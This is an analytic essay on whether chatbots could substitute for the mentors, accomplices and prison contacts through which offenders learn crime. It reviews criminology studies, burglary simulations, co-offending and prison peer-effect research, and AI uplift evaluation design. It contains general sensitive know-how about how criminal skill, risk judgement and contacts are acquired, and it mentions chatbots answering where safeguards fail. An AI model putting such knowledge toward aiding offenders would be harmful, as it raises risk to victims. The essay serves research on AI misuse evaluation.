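# Can chatbots replace the apprenticeship networks through which criminals acquire skills?

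## What would it mean for a chatbot to replace a criminal apprenticeship?

Crime takes skill, and many offenders learn from people who already have it. In *The Professional Thief* (1937), a thief using the name Chic Conwell describes how he learned to steal, with commentary by the criminologist Edwin Sutherland. *Mentors and Criminal Achievement* (Morselli, Tremblay and McCarthy, 2006) examines what such teachers do for an offender's career. Offenders also learn from accomplices, prison acquaintances and members of underground forums (online discussion sites where people trade criminal tools, services and advice), and together these people form an apprenticeship network. Since late 2022, beginners have also been able to turn to chatbots, AI systems that answer a person's questions in conversation while the person does the work.

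Two hypothetical beginners want to make a living from confidence tricks, frauds in which the swindler first wins the victim's trust. One of them knows a woman who has done it for twenty years. She lets him watch, then gives him a small part, and afterwards tells him that he talked too fast and that the man in the hotel bar was suspicious long before he showed it. She decides which people to leave alone. She also knows someone who can turn the takings into usable money and who will deal with the beginner because she vouches for him. When an attempt fails, she laughs it off and he tries again.

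The other beginner sits alone with a chatbot. Its training covered far more writing about fraud than the older swindler ever read, it is available at any hour, and where its safeguards fail it will answer his questions. But it can work only from what he types, so if he did not notice the man in the hotel bar, its advice will not take that man into account. He also finishes the conversation without knowing anyone in the trade.

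The older swindler is a mentor, meaning an experienced offender who directly helps a less experienced one to commit crime. People also use the word more loosely. *The intangible benefits of criminal mentorship* (Ouellet, Bouchard and Thomas, 2022) uses a definition that stresses direct support in crime, and many of the offenders who said they had had a mentor did not have one by that definition. The swindler's lessons in method are tutelage, which differs from growing up among people who think fraud is acceptable.

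### Know-how that nobody has written down

Some of what she passes on is tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully write down, and which they usually learn through watching, practice and correction. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who named the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same line, because experts often cannot explain their own decisions.

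The sociologist Harry Collins (2010) argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three kinds of knowledge, each of which has stayed unwritten for a different reason.

Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could tell but does not. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls it tacit "for no deep reason": people keep secrets, or the teacher does not realise that the learner needs telling. The name of a buyer who pays promptly and keeps quiet is an example. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Collins's example is balancing on a bicycle, and a pickpocket's touch would be another. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. Cycling through traffic requires it, since the rider must know how drivers in that city expect cyclists to behave. Collins notes that this differs between Amsterdam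 and Delhi, in a passage from his book that Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* reprints. The criminal counterpart might be knowing how people in a given trade talk, what they regard as a fair split, and which questions mark the asker as an outsider or a policeman.

*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* disputes the last category, arguing that social interaction can explain these abilities without assuming that any knowledge belongs to the group itself. The disagreement changes little for a beginner, because on either view the way to learn is to spend time with other people.

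Collins ranks the three kinds of knowledge by how hard they are to state explicitly, with relational knowledge the easiest, somatic knowledge harder and collective knowledge the hardest. A chatbot that works in words should therefore be best at teaching relational knowledge. According to Commoncog's summary of the book, the order of difficulty is roughly reversed for people, who pick up the customs of those around them almost without noticing but struggle to learn things that nobody has thought to mention. The knowledge that is hardest to put into a chatbot's answer may therefore be the easiest for an apprentice to learn, provided the apprentice has company. Real skills, certainly including confidence tricks, mix all three kinds.

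Collins first came to the subject through physics. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Several people had tried to build one from journal articles, preprints and internal reports, but nobody Collins interviewed had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it repeatedly, or hired someone who had worked there.

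Written accounts sometimes left out details that looked too trivial to print. Fifty years later, in *Physics Today*'s *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the example of a single lead running from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode. Builders who had seen a working laser put up an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Builders with only a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. In other cases people withheld information, and one scientist told Collins that he gave visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Written instructions could also mislead by being too exact. A source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very fine. That defeated one group entirely, while an American laboratory used lengths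 of aluminium banister rail and succeeded completely.

The study does not prove that writing can never convey a skill. Collins allowed that someone might reinvent the laser without help, and found that visits often failed too, because scientists at the source laboratories did not understand their own machines. The early articles were also poor teaching material, since they were written to establish who was first. More importantly, readers cannot ask a journal article questions. Once someone has published that the lead must be short, a chatbot trained on that text can tell a user in seconds, and chatbots may be able to pass on much relational knowledge this way.

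A harder problem is what Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, calls "mismatched salience", where the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask. Two people working side by side solve this by looking. A visitor to the failed laboratory would see the capacitor on the bench, but a chatbot can take account of it only if the learner mentions it or happens to photograph it. Sometimes the teacher does not know what matters either. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins, points out that some builders made the lead short only because they were copying a design with a short lead, and doubts that this counts as knowledge. Perhaps it does not, but the laser worked, because the builders had something in front of them to copy.

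### What an apprenticeship network may supply

Know-how is only part of what the older swindler gives her apprentice. A network of this kind may supply six things:

1. Instruction with correction. Someone shows the beginner how to do it, watches the attempt and points out the mistake.
2. Judgement about risk: which targets to avoid, when to walk away, how much attention a given crime attracts.
3. Tools and materials, including those that a stranger could not buy.
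4. Partners and buyers. Some crimes need several people, and committing a crime with others (co-offending) means finding them first. Stolen goods and stolen data are worth little to a thief who cannot sell them.
5. Reputation. Offenders cannot sue a partner who cheats them, so they want someone to vouch for a newcomer.
6. Encouragement and norms. The network offers company, a sense of belonging, and a set of views about what is acceptable and what a setback means. Newcomers to cybercrime value these social ties as much as the knowledge itself, according to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI in the cybercrime world.

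Criminologists use the term "criminal capital" for the skills, knowledge and contacts that make a person more successful at crime, and most of the list fits under that heading. Encouragement fits less well, but it matters because a beginner who gives up after two attempts never acquires the skill, however good the instructions were. The sapphire study suggests how encouragement helps. A group in Glasgow was trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. In 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week with them. Neither visit produced the measurement, but the Glasgow group had seen how carefully the Russians worked and came away sure that the Russian result was right. That confidence kept them trying through months of failure until they succeeded in the summer of 1999. Collins concludes that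 the surer learners are that something can be done, the longer they will keep trying.

### Teaching, doing the work, and supplying company

AI could teach a beginner to do something new, do the work itself, or supply contacts and support, for instance by finding partners or encouraging a discouraged beginner to continue. Each possibility needs separate evidence, because an AI system might teach very well but be no help in finding a buyer.

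An agent is an AI system that carries out a task itself by using a computer, with little human direction. The same underlying model can serve as a chatbot or an agent, depending on whether the user or the AI performs the task. Delegation means having an agent or a hired person do a task instead of learning to do it. The practice is older than AI. Cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of ready-made criminal tools and labour, already lets buyers with little skill commit crimes that once required much more. Collins describes a similar change in physics, where a difficult experiment becomes routine once someone packages it as a "turnkey" method and users no longer need the tacit knowledge.

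An offender who delegates work to an AI agent does not become more skilled, so a beginner stays a beginner and is stuck if the agent stops working or starts refusing. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* makes the underlying point about typing, that a machine's ability to type doesn't show what a human typist knows. The victim suffers the same loss whether the offender learned the skill or delegated the work, but the distinction matters in judging whether AI has replaced a *teacher*.

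Experimenters can partly distinguish a chatbot that teaches a person from one that does the task for them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people without AI, the AI without people, and people and AI together. If the AI alone does as well as the person with AI, the person may have contributed nothing beyond passing on its output. This design would not show whether the person had learned anything. To test that, the experimenter would have to have them repeat the task without the AI.

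### Two questions inside the word "replace"

Economists call two goods substitutes when one can stand in for the other, and complements when each makes the other more useful. AI is a substitute for human teachers if it helps people who already have a teacher less than people who don't, or if it leads people to stop seeking one. It is a complement if it helps people who already have a teacher more.

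The definition of a substitute contains two questions that writers often confuse: whether AI adds less skill for people who have a mentor, and whether offenders choose to stop seeking mentors. An experimenter could in principle answer the first by comparing how much skill people with and without a teacher gain from AI. An experiment that assigns teachers to some participants cannot answer the second, because the participants don't choose whether to have one.

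A chatbot could match a mentor's teaching without adding to every criminal's skills or replacing the mentor. Suppose it gives exactly the lessons a mentor would give. An apprentice who has already had those lessons would learn nothing new, but a loner would learn a great deal. Beginners might still look for mentors, because they would need someone to buy the goods and vouch for them.

Suppose that a chatbot's advice mixes good ideas with bad ones, and only an experienced offender can tell them apart. A beginner with a mentor then gains more from it than one without. Yet beginners might still drop their mentors, since a chatbot takes no share of the proceeds and can't trade their names for a lighter sentence, as a mentor could. They could easily overlook that its records might identify them to the police. By the definitions above, this chatbot is both a complement and a substitute. It would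 also leave some beginners less capable than they would have been without it, because they gave up the mentor who could have told them which advice to follow. A claim that AI "replaces" criminal mentors therefore means little unless its author specifies which question it answers.

### Uplift compared with what?

The usual measure of AI's contribution to harm is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with a stated alternative. An uplift study is an experiment that measures this, usually by giving AI to one randomly chosen group and not to another. Definitions of uplift vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the British government's AI institute ties the term to harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for differences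 between versions of a model. The paper also criticises the term for implying improvement, since the true effect of AI may be zero or negative.

The stated alternative does most of the work in the definition. Vaccaro and colleagues compare AI with the conventional tools already available, such as search engines and documentation, and express the result as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

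A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and 5 means that people performed five times as well with it. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has made a new kind of offender possible. But "without AI" can describe people with very different access to help. A beginner with only a search engine may score zero. Help from a cousin in the trade may raise that beginner's score above zero, which would make the ratio finite even though the chatbot is the same.

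The right comparison depends on whom the experimenter is worried about. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that uplift is clearly defined only with an explicit threat model, which describes the actor and the actor's motives and resources. They also distinguish uplift in knowledge, such as the ability to describe a procedure, from uplift in the practical skill of carrying it out. Their study at Los Alamos, an American national laboratory, kept participants apart because the researchers had a lone actor in mind, and they note that a threat from groups would call for a different design. An isolated participant is a fair stand-in for an offender who has no one to ask. Criminologists would have to establish how many offenders are in that position and how much the others get from the people they know.

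## What do beginners get from criminal mentors and accomplices?

Criminologists have long asked how many offenders have no one to ask, and what the others get from the people they know. In his 1937 commentary on *The Professional Thief*, Edwin Sutherland argued that nobody joined the small elite of professional thieves just by deciding to steal for a living, or even by stealing every day. In his account, working professionals had to pick the newcomer out, train him and accept him as one of their own.

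Sutherland later developed a general theory, differential association, and completed its final version in 1947. It holds that people learn crime much as they learn anything else, from those they are close to, and that they learn methods as well as motives. Later writers most often quote its claim about motives, which is that a person turns to crime when the views he has picked up in favour of breaking the law outweigh those against it. Companions influence him more if he sees them often, has known them for a long time, met them early in life or looks up to them.

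### Lessons as well as attitudes

McCarthy (1996), in *Attitudes and Actions of Others*, complained that researchers had come to treat differential association as a theory wholly or mainly about attitudes. A study in that tradition might ask whether a teenager's friends approve of theft, but not whether any of them had shown the teenager how to steal. On McCarthy's reading, Sutherland cared just as much about tutelage in criminal methods, so a study that leaves it out tests only half the theory.

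McCarthy tested the full version on 390 homeless adolescents in Toronto, about two-thirds of them male, who filled in an anonymous questionnaire in 1987 and 1988. It covered theft and drug selling since leaving home, the company they kept, their attitudes to crime and, in six questions, the instruction other people had offered them in particular crimes. McCarthy modelled theft and drug selling with and without those six questions. Including them improved the models for both crimes, which suggests that instruction is more than a symptom of bad company. A researcher who ignores it may therefore attribute some of its effect to attitudes.

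The models predicted offending, however, not ability. A teenager who has had lessons in theft may steal more often without stealing any better.

McCarthy and Hagan (1995), in *Getting into Street Crime*, had already studied the same young people to explain how associating with offenders might lead to skill. In their account, someone deeply involved with other offenders meets people willing to teach and acquires criminal capital from them, which includes attitudes as well as skills. Tutelage is the link between knowing criminals and being able to do what they do. Friends who approve of theft but cannot explain how to do it would leave a beginner willing to steal but without the skill to do it well.

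### What a mentor adds

Morselli and colleagues interviewed 268 men in five federal prisons in Quebec, for about two hours each, about their backgrounds, crimes, contacts and earnings in the three years before prison. They measured criminal success by illegal income and by time spent incarcerated.

Of these men, 39% said that a mentor had introduced them to a criminal environment. The mentors were on average 11.4 years older than their protégés. The men usually met them in late adolescence or early adulthood, when most offenders are losing interest in crime. This timing suggests that a mentor often has less influence on whether a young man first offends than on whether he continues and becomes more skilled when he might otherwise have stopped. Morselli and colleagues trace the relationship to a lack of parental supervision, which leaves boys free to meet accomplished offenders, who then take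 over some of the supervising.

Men who had had a mentor earned more and were punished less. Morselli and colleagues used path analysis, a statistical method that splits the link between two things into a direct part and a part that runs through other measured factors. The link between mentors and higher earnings was indirect, so having a mentor does not seem to raise income by itself. The link between mentors and less punishment was direct, which means only that none of the other measured factors accounts for it. Avoiding punishment was the clearer benefit. Mentors may have taught their protégés which risks to avoid, or shielded them from the police in some other way, but the model cannot distinguish between these explanations.

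Ouellet and colleagues studied the life stories of 28 offenders to learn what mentors do. Half of the offenders said they had had a mentor, though often only in a loose sense of the word. They described two broad kinds of benefit. One was know-how, which included practical skills and high-level career advice. The other was social: a partner to work with, a better reputation or protection, and enough independence to succeed alone.

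Independence belongs on this list because an apprenticeship ordinarily aims to make the mentor unnecessary. Much of the rest would be hard to put in a manual. A manual might cover the skills and perhaps some of the advice, but a reputation depends on what other offenders think of the person vouching for the newcomer.

The two studies also used the word "mentor" differently. Quebec's 39% counts men who credited someone with bringing them into a criminal environment, which could include an older acquaintance who made introductions but taught nothing. The share who received sustained instruction may well be smaller, and the life stories give some reason to think so.

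### What skilled burglars know

Psychologists understand what experienced offenders know and beginners don't better for burglary than for any other crime. In *Learning on the job*, Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019) simulated a street of five terraced houses on a computer and asked 161 men to burgle one of them. The men included 56 experienced burglars and 50 other offenders, all in British prisons. The other 55 were non-offenders from Portsmouth, whom the researchers recruited through places such as job centres so that their incomes and occupations would resemble the burglars'. Each man could look around for as long as he liked, choose a house and take any of up to 159 objects, bearing in mind that somebody might disturb him. The software logged his movements.

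The burglars walked farther before choosing a house, an average of 115 metres against 80 for the non-offenders, in about the same time. Two of the five houses were easier to get in and out of, so someone choosing at random would have picked one of them 40% of the time. 73% of the burglars picked one, compared with 44% of the other offenders and 49% of the non-offenders. Indoors, the burglars spent the largest share of their time on the floor with the most valuable contents. The three most valuable small items were hidden together, and about a quarter of the burglars found them, roughly twice the rate in the other groups.

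The difference in which entrance the men used was less clear. Burglars used the less visible one more often (52%, against 38% and 31%), and Nee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 4% of the time if the groups behaved alike. But their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also grouped the men partly by how knowledgeably they talked during the simulated burglary and the interview afterwards, so some of the contrast between experts and the rest may come from that selection.

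The most awkward result is that the experienced burglars did not steal more valuable goods than the non-offenders. Their hauls were worth €2,571 on average, compared with €2,927 for the non-offenders, a difference small enough to be chance. Non-offenders took large, obvious things such as televisions and computers, while the burglars took fewer and lighter items. Nee and colleagues reasonably call the non-offenders' result unrealistic, because the simulation recorded what the goods were worth but nobody had to carry a television through the streets or find a buyer. In an earlier pilot with six former burglars and six students, the former burglars did steal more valuable goods. Participants in that pilot behaved almost identically in a real house and a simulated copy, which gives some reassurance about the method.

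Nee and colleagues describe three changes that come with practice in any skilled activity, including burglary. Experts notice relevant details without trying to. They recognise familiar combinations of details as a single pattern, with a response attached. Eventually they act on the pattern without thinking, which frees their attention for surprises. Much of this knowledge is tacit, or hard to put into words. A young burglar in a later experiment, trying to explain his choice of target, said "you just, kind of know, when you see the house".

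Nee and colleagues credit this skill to repetition. One of their burglars compared it to doing crosswords from the same newspaper until you get to know how the setter thinks. The experiment did not compare burglars who had a teacher with burglars who had none, so it can't show how much of the skill they learned from others. But earlier memory experiments that Nee and colleagues describe give a reason to doubt that being told would be enough. Burglars were best at recognising the features of houses that matter to a burglar, followed by other offenders, then police officers, then students. The police officers presumably knew a good deal about burglary, but had learned it through police work rather than by committing burglaries.

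Burglars seem to learn the basics early. In *A comparison of younger and older burglars undertaking virtual burglaries*, Meenaghan, Nee and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the same simulation with 36 burglars who had entered prison at 20 or younger and 32 who had entered later. The two groups averaged about 20 and 39 years old. Most men in both groups chose the safer houses and the less visible entrance, and the two groups found about as many hidden items. The older men walked less inside the house (119 metres against 153) and took fewer bulky goods. They also took longer to choose a house (132 seconds against 77), which the researchers had not expected and which may reflect caution more than skill.

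These younger men were hardly beginners. By rough estimates they had committed about 200 burglaries each, compared with about 270 for the older group, and the average age at first burglary across both groups was 15 and a half. The experiment therefore compares two stages of experience in groups that also differ in age, and it doesn't cover the first few months, when a teacher would presumably help most. In the interviews, however, 82% of the older burglars said they always or usually worked alone, against 29% of the younger ones. Most of the older burglars either no longer needed what the younger ones were getting from companions or no longer thought it was worth a share of the proceeds.

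### Accomplices as teachers

Accomplices are much more common than mentors. *A systematic review and Bayesian meta-analysis of co-offending characteristics* (2025) combines 110 studies from 17 countries and estimates that 29% of offences involve more than one offender, and that about half of all offenders commit their crimes with others. The share of offenders is higher partly because every joint offence involves at least two people. Groups are small, with 2.7 people on average, and joint offending is more common among the young.

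Co-offending also tends to decline with experience. Carrington's *Co-offending and the development of the delinquent career* used police data to divide 55,336 Canadian offenders into a very active 3% and a less active 97%. Among the less active teenagers, the share of offences committed with others fell as they gained experience. This would happen if beginners learn from accomplices and then leave them, but also if teenagers simply do most things in groups and do so less as they get older.

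If accomplices teach, they usually have little time to do it. *Offence versatility among co-offenders* (Bright, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research showing that most partnerships end after a single joint offence, although prolific offenders more often keep accomplices they know. A beginner may still learn a lot from one evening with someone competent, or a little from each of several people, but a one-time partner is unlikely to watch his later attempts and correct repeated mistakes, as a long-term mentor could.

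Bright and colleagues' own study bears on who might be teaching whom. They analysed 333,326 crime events for which police in Sydney had charged someone between 2011 and 2015. Their model estimates which kinds of crime each group of offenders is likely to commit, given its members' past crimes. They use "market crimes" to mean offences that involve selling something illegal, such as drug dealing.

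For a pair of offenders, let *E* be the share with a previous recorded offence of a given kind (0, ½ or 1), and let *M* be 1 if only one of them has such a record and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside the terms that do not depend on experience, the model multiplies the pair's relative likelihood of committing that kind of crime by

exp(1.875*E* + *mM*)

where *m* is 2.225 for market crime, 0.388 for property crime and −0.351 for violent crime. The results, taking two newcomers as 1, are:

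| Kind of crime | Two experienced offenders | One experienced, one new | Two newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 6.5 | 23.6 | 1 |
| Property | 6.5 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Violent | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1 |

These figures differ from those in Bright and colleagues' worked example. The coefficient of 1.875 is the sum of two terms in their model, 0.752 for experience in general and 1.123 for its additional effect when people offend in a group. Their example uses only the first term, which gives 13.5 for a mixed pair and 2.1 for two experienced offenders in market crime, and makes the two kinds of pair about equal in property crime. Since every pair is a group, the calculation should include the second term as well. The finding for market crime then still holds by a wide margin, but two experienced offenders are much likelier to commit property crime than a mixed pair. A newcomer with an experienced partner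 is still likelier to commit property crime than two newcomers are.

In the model, past accomplices also matter when an offender acts alone. Having had one with a record for a given kind of crime raises the relative likelihood of that crime by about 25%, after allowing for the offender's own record.

Bright and colleagues conclude that newcomers learn skills from experienced partners in market and property crime. That is a reasonable reading, particularly for drug dealing, where a newcomer needs both know-how and contacts. But the police records show only who was charged together, not whether anyone taught skills. A dealer might take on an inexperienced courier because the courier is cheap and will carry the risk, and teach him almost nothing. "New" here also means new to the police data since 2011, so many of these people may have been selling drugs for years.

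Some offenders seem to recruit others repeatedly. *Searching for influencing actors in co-offending networks* (2017) examines eight years of arrests in Sacramento, California, and identifies 1,092 "recruiters" among 80,245 offenders. They made up 1.4% of the offenders and 6% of the arrests, and they offended with a disproportionate number of younger and less experienced people. If recruiters also teach, a small number of people may do much of the teaching, and many beginners would lose a way in if one of them were gone. But recruiters may not train the people they recruit, and Bright and colleagues cite other research in which accomplices tend to have similar levels of experience. Two beginners can work things out together without either being the teacher.

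### The people these studies miss

Nearly all of this evidence concerns offenders who had been caught, which is a serious problem for a study of skill. If mentors help people stay out of prison, the men whose mentors helped them most are the least likely to appear in a sample of prisoners like the one from Quebec. The 39% could therefore understate how common mentors are among successful offenders, and the comparison with unmentored prisoners could understate how much mentors help. The bias could also run the other way, because police may watch well-connected offenders more closely.

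Arrest data have a similar gap. Only 3.3% of the Sydney events involved more than one known offender, far below the 29% in the international review, and some of the apparently solo offenders must have had accomplices who got away. Bright and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding a randomly chosen extra person to 5% of the events, and their main conclusions held. But the accomplices who escape are unlikely to be random. If experienced offenders are better at getting away, police records are especially likely to miss pairs in which one offender was teaching the other.

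Interviews have a different problem, because they rely on people's memories of their own lives. A prisoner may describe an older acquaintance as a mentor because it makes a better story, or forget the friend who taught him something dull but useful. Even if a successful offender did have a mentor, the mentor may not have caused the success, since experienced offenders may choose the most promising beginners.

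Most of the people in the studies of skill and mentoring were men. The Quebec prisoners and the participants in both burglary experiments were all men, while a third of McCarthy's sample was female. *Gendered Pathways into Co-offending Among a Sample of Adult Burglary and Robbery*, a study of 400 prisoners in Minnesota, found that women were as likely as men to have had accomplices, but more likely to have acted as accomplices themselves and to have offended with a romantic partner or a relative. A woman who learns burglary from her boyfriend may not think of him as a mentor, and a questionnaire designed around men's criminal careers could easily miss him.

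### Are mentors necessary?

About six in ten of the Quebec prisoners and half of the people in the life-story study named no mentor. A mentor is therefore not necessary for a criminal career, or at least not for the kind that ends in prison. Sutherland's claim about professional thieves still holds, but partly by definition, because nobody can become a professional thief alone if the term means someone whom other professional thieves have trained and accepted.

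Many of the men without a mentor presumably still learned some things from accomplices, relatives or people they met in prison. None of these studies counts the offenders who had nobody to teach them. The lone beginners assumed in some uplift studies certainly exist, but we don't know how common they are.

A shortage of mentors may still prevent some crime. These samples include only people who had managed to offend, so they would miss someone who wanted to become a fraudster, found no one to show him how and took a job in a warehouse. A chatbot would make the most difference to people like him if it could teach them what they could not find out, but studies of known offenders cannot be used to estimate how many there are. For the majority who offended without a mentor, what a chatbot could add depends on which parts of the apprenticeship they lacked.

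The evidence for those parts is uneven:

| What a network may supply | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction with correction | Good for instruction, none for correction | McCarthy's tutelage questions; practical skills in Ouellet and colleagues' life stories |
| Judgement about risk | Moderate | Lower costs in Morselli and colleagues; career advice in the life stories. Nee and colleagues credit burglars' judgement to practice |
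| Tools and materials | None | No study here measured them |
| Partners and buyers | Good for partners, none for buyers | Partnerships in the life stories; mixed pairs in Bright and colleagues' data |
| Reputation | Limited | The life stories, which also mention protection |
| Encouragement and norms | Moderate for norms, none for encouragement after failure | Attitudes and company in McCarthy's models |

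## Does criminal company cause the skill, or do able offenders find each other?

The Quebec prisoners who had mentors were more successful criminals than those who didn't, but the mentors may have chosen men who would have done well anyway. Suppose 100 beginners take up fraud. Forty have a talent for it and will make $50,000 a year, and the other sixty will make $20,000. Experienced swindlers, who are good judges of talent, recruit 30 of the talented beginners and 10 of the others, but teach them nothing. The recruits average $42,500 a year and everyone else averages $25,000. A criminologist who interviewed all 100 would find that the mentored ones earned 70% more, but the whole gap would come from selection.

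Adjusting for age, schooling and past offences removes selection bias only if those factors account for differences in talent, and a questionnaire is unlikely to measure traits such as charm. Selection could also hide a real benefit of mentoring, for instance if swindlers mostly took on less able relatives out of family duty. Randomly assigning mentors to beginners would show whether mentoring improves skill, but nobody will run that experiment. Prisons come closest to it, because inmates don't choose who else is serving a sentence at the same time.

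### Burglars among burglars in Florida

Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen (2007), in *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, followed 8,216 young people who left 169 juvenile facilities in Florida between July 1997 and June 1999. They compared youths who had passed through the same facility at different times. This avoids the selection problem in comparing different facilities, which arises because officials send different kinds of offender to different places. If the timing of a youth's stay is random, so is the difference in company. For example, two young burglars might attend the same boot camp six months apart, one when half the others had burglary records and one when two-thirds did.

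For burglary, the heart of their regression is

R = *a*HP + *b*(1 − H)P + controls

R is 1 if the youth faced a new burglary charge within a year of release and 0 otherwise. P is the share of his fellow residents with a burglary record, weighted by the days each overlapped with him. H is 1 if he already had a burglary record and 0 otherwise. So *a* measures the effect of burglars' company on a youth with a burglary record, and *b* measures its effect on one without. The controls include two baselines for each facility, one for youths with a burglary record and one for those without, so youths are compared only with others in the same facility.

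The estimate of *a* was 0.19, while *b* was −0.02, too close to zero to be meaningful. A rise of 16 percentage points in P, which is one standard deviation across the whole sample, therefore adds about 3 points to an experienced youth's chance of a new burglary charge. Bayer and colleagues describe this as a rise from 13.6% to 16.6%. The starting figure is probably too low, because they also give 13.6% as the rate for the entire sample, including youths with no burglary on record. Within a single facility, P varied only about half as much, so a rise of one standard deviation there adds about 1.5 points.

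The same pattern appeared for petty theft, felony and misdemeanour drug offences, aggravated assault and felony sex offences. The results for petty theft, felony drugs and assault were significant only by a lenient test. The pattern did not appear for car theft, grand larceny, robbery or weapons offences. For youths with no record of the crime in question, company made no clear difference for any of the ten crimes.

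The method is valid only if the timing was down to chance. Bayer and colleagues used each youth's background to predict his risk of reoffending, then checked whether youths with a higher predicted risk had also met worse company. They had when compared across facilities, but the relationship almost disappeared within a facility. Courts also don't seem to have sent groups of friends to the same place together. Youths who left a facility within a week of each other were barely more likely than others there to share a postcode (2.8% against 2.7%).

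Bayer and colleagues suggest that burglars' company affects only other burglars because a lesson is most useful to someone who already specialises in that crime. A youth who has never burgled a house may pick up a useful tip but have no reason to use it. The data would not show what he had learned, because they record only criminal charges.

### Do beginners gain less?

Damm and Gorinas (2016), in *Prison as a Criminal School*, applied a similar method to Danes aged 18 to 21 who were in prison for the first time. They distinguish "introductory" effects, in which inmates take up a new kind of crime, from "reinforcing" effects, in which inmates become more involved in a kind they already commit. They found little sign of introductory effects. Reinforcing effects appeared for some crimes, including drug offences and a category that combined theft, burglary and handling stolen goods, but they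 were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the relevant offenders raised reoffending by 1 or 2%. In the published version, Damm and Gorinas (2020) add that more experienced criminals had an especially strong influence.

Two larger studies reached a different conclusion about beginners. *Building Criminal Networks in Prison* (Philippe 2024) used French cell-sharing records for about 190,000 inmates. Each additional cellmate with a drug conviction raised an inmate's chance of returning to prison for a drug crime within a year by about 7%, from a base of 3 in 100. For property crime, the equivalent increase was about 5%. The drug effect was much the same whether or not the inmate was himself in prison for drugs. French prisons do not assign cells at random, but the effects mostly disappeared when Philippe replaced the real cellmates in the data with other inmates who had changed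 cells in the same prison that week.

Johnsen and Khoury (2024), in *Peer Effects in Prison*, examined 141,018 prison stays in Norway and found that beginners may even gain more from criminal company than other prisoners do. A one-standard-deviation increase in fellow inmates' past arrests raised the chance of a new charge within a year by 1.4 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points among people in prison for the first time. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the two groups differ. Norwegians serving time for traffic or violent offences also became more likely to commit other kinds of crime after meeting more experienced inmates. The Florida and Danish studies did not find this spread into new kinds of crime.

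The studies may disagree partly because they define experience differently. The Florida study counted any earlier charge for the same crime. The French study counted only the current conviction, so a man serving time for burglary was classed as new to drug crime even if he had sold drugs for years. The Norwegian first-timers were new to prison, but not necessarily to crime. None of these studies isolates people who had never offended, though the Florida comparison comes closest to separating youths who knew a particular crime from those who did not.

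A fourth body of evidence contradicts all of this. Harris (2014), in *A Study of Prison Peer Effects under Essential Heterogeneity*, matched people leaving Pennsylvania prisons for the first time to everyone they had shared a double cell with. *Do Cellmates Matter*, which grew out of that work, reports that cellmates with more criminal experience either made no difference to reoffending or reduced it. Seeing an older cellmate serve a fifth sentence may persuade people to give up crime.

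Cellmates may also lower recorded reoffending by teaching each other how to avoid the police. Researchers see only the crimes that lead to an arrest or a charge, so they could mistake this effect for cellmates putting each other off crime. In Denmark, the police solved about a fifth of reported crimes in the 1980s and 1990s. The Quebec mentors may have taught people how to avoid the police, and if cellmates do too, some of the people they taught best would appear in these studies as rehabilitated.

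### Skill, contacts or attitudes

Even a clean causal effect does not show that anybody learned a skill. Fellow inmates could pass on know-how, become partners or suppliers after release, or make crime seem more normal. These explanations predict different things:

| What researchers could observe | If skill passes between inmates | If they gain contacts | If attitudes spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes that increase | Those that take skill | Those that need partners, suppliers or buyers | Most kinds, including impulsive ones |
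| Inmates who go home to distant places | Effect lasts | Effect fades | Effect lasts |
| Several companions with the same background | The first few matter most | Each one adds something | No clear prediction |
| Later arrests together | No change | More | No change |
| Success per crime | Higher takings, fewer arrests | May also improve | No improvement |

The strongest evidence that cellmates provide contacts rather than skills comes from the distance between their home towns. In France, Philippe found that an additional cellmate with a drug conviction raised a prisoner's chance of returning to prison for drugs by up to 21% if the two came from the same town, and by about 10% if they came from different towns within 30 kilometres of each other. Beyond that there was no effect. Knowing how to sell drugs should still be useful in another town, whereas a supplier is useful only if the buyer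 can reach him. Distance could also matter because some know-how is local, or because men from the same town talk to each other more. But Philippe also found that the effect grew steadily with each additional cellmate. If cellmates were mainly teaching the basics, the first should have mattered more than the fourth, because there would have been little left to learn by then.

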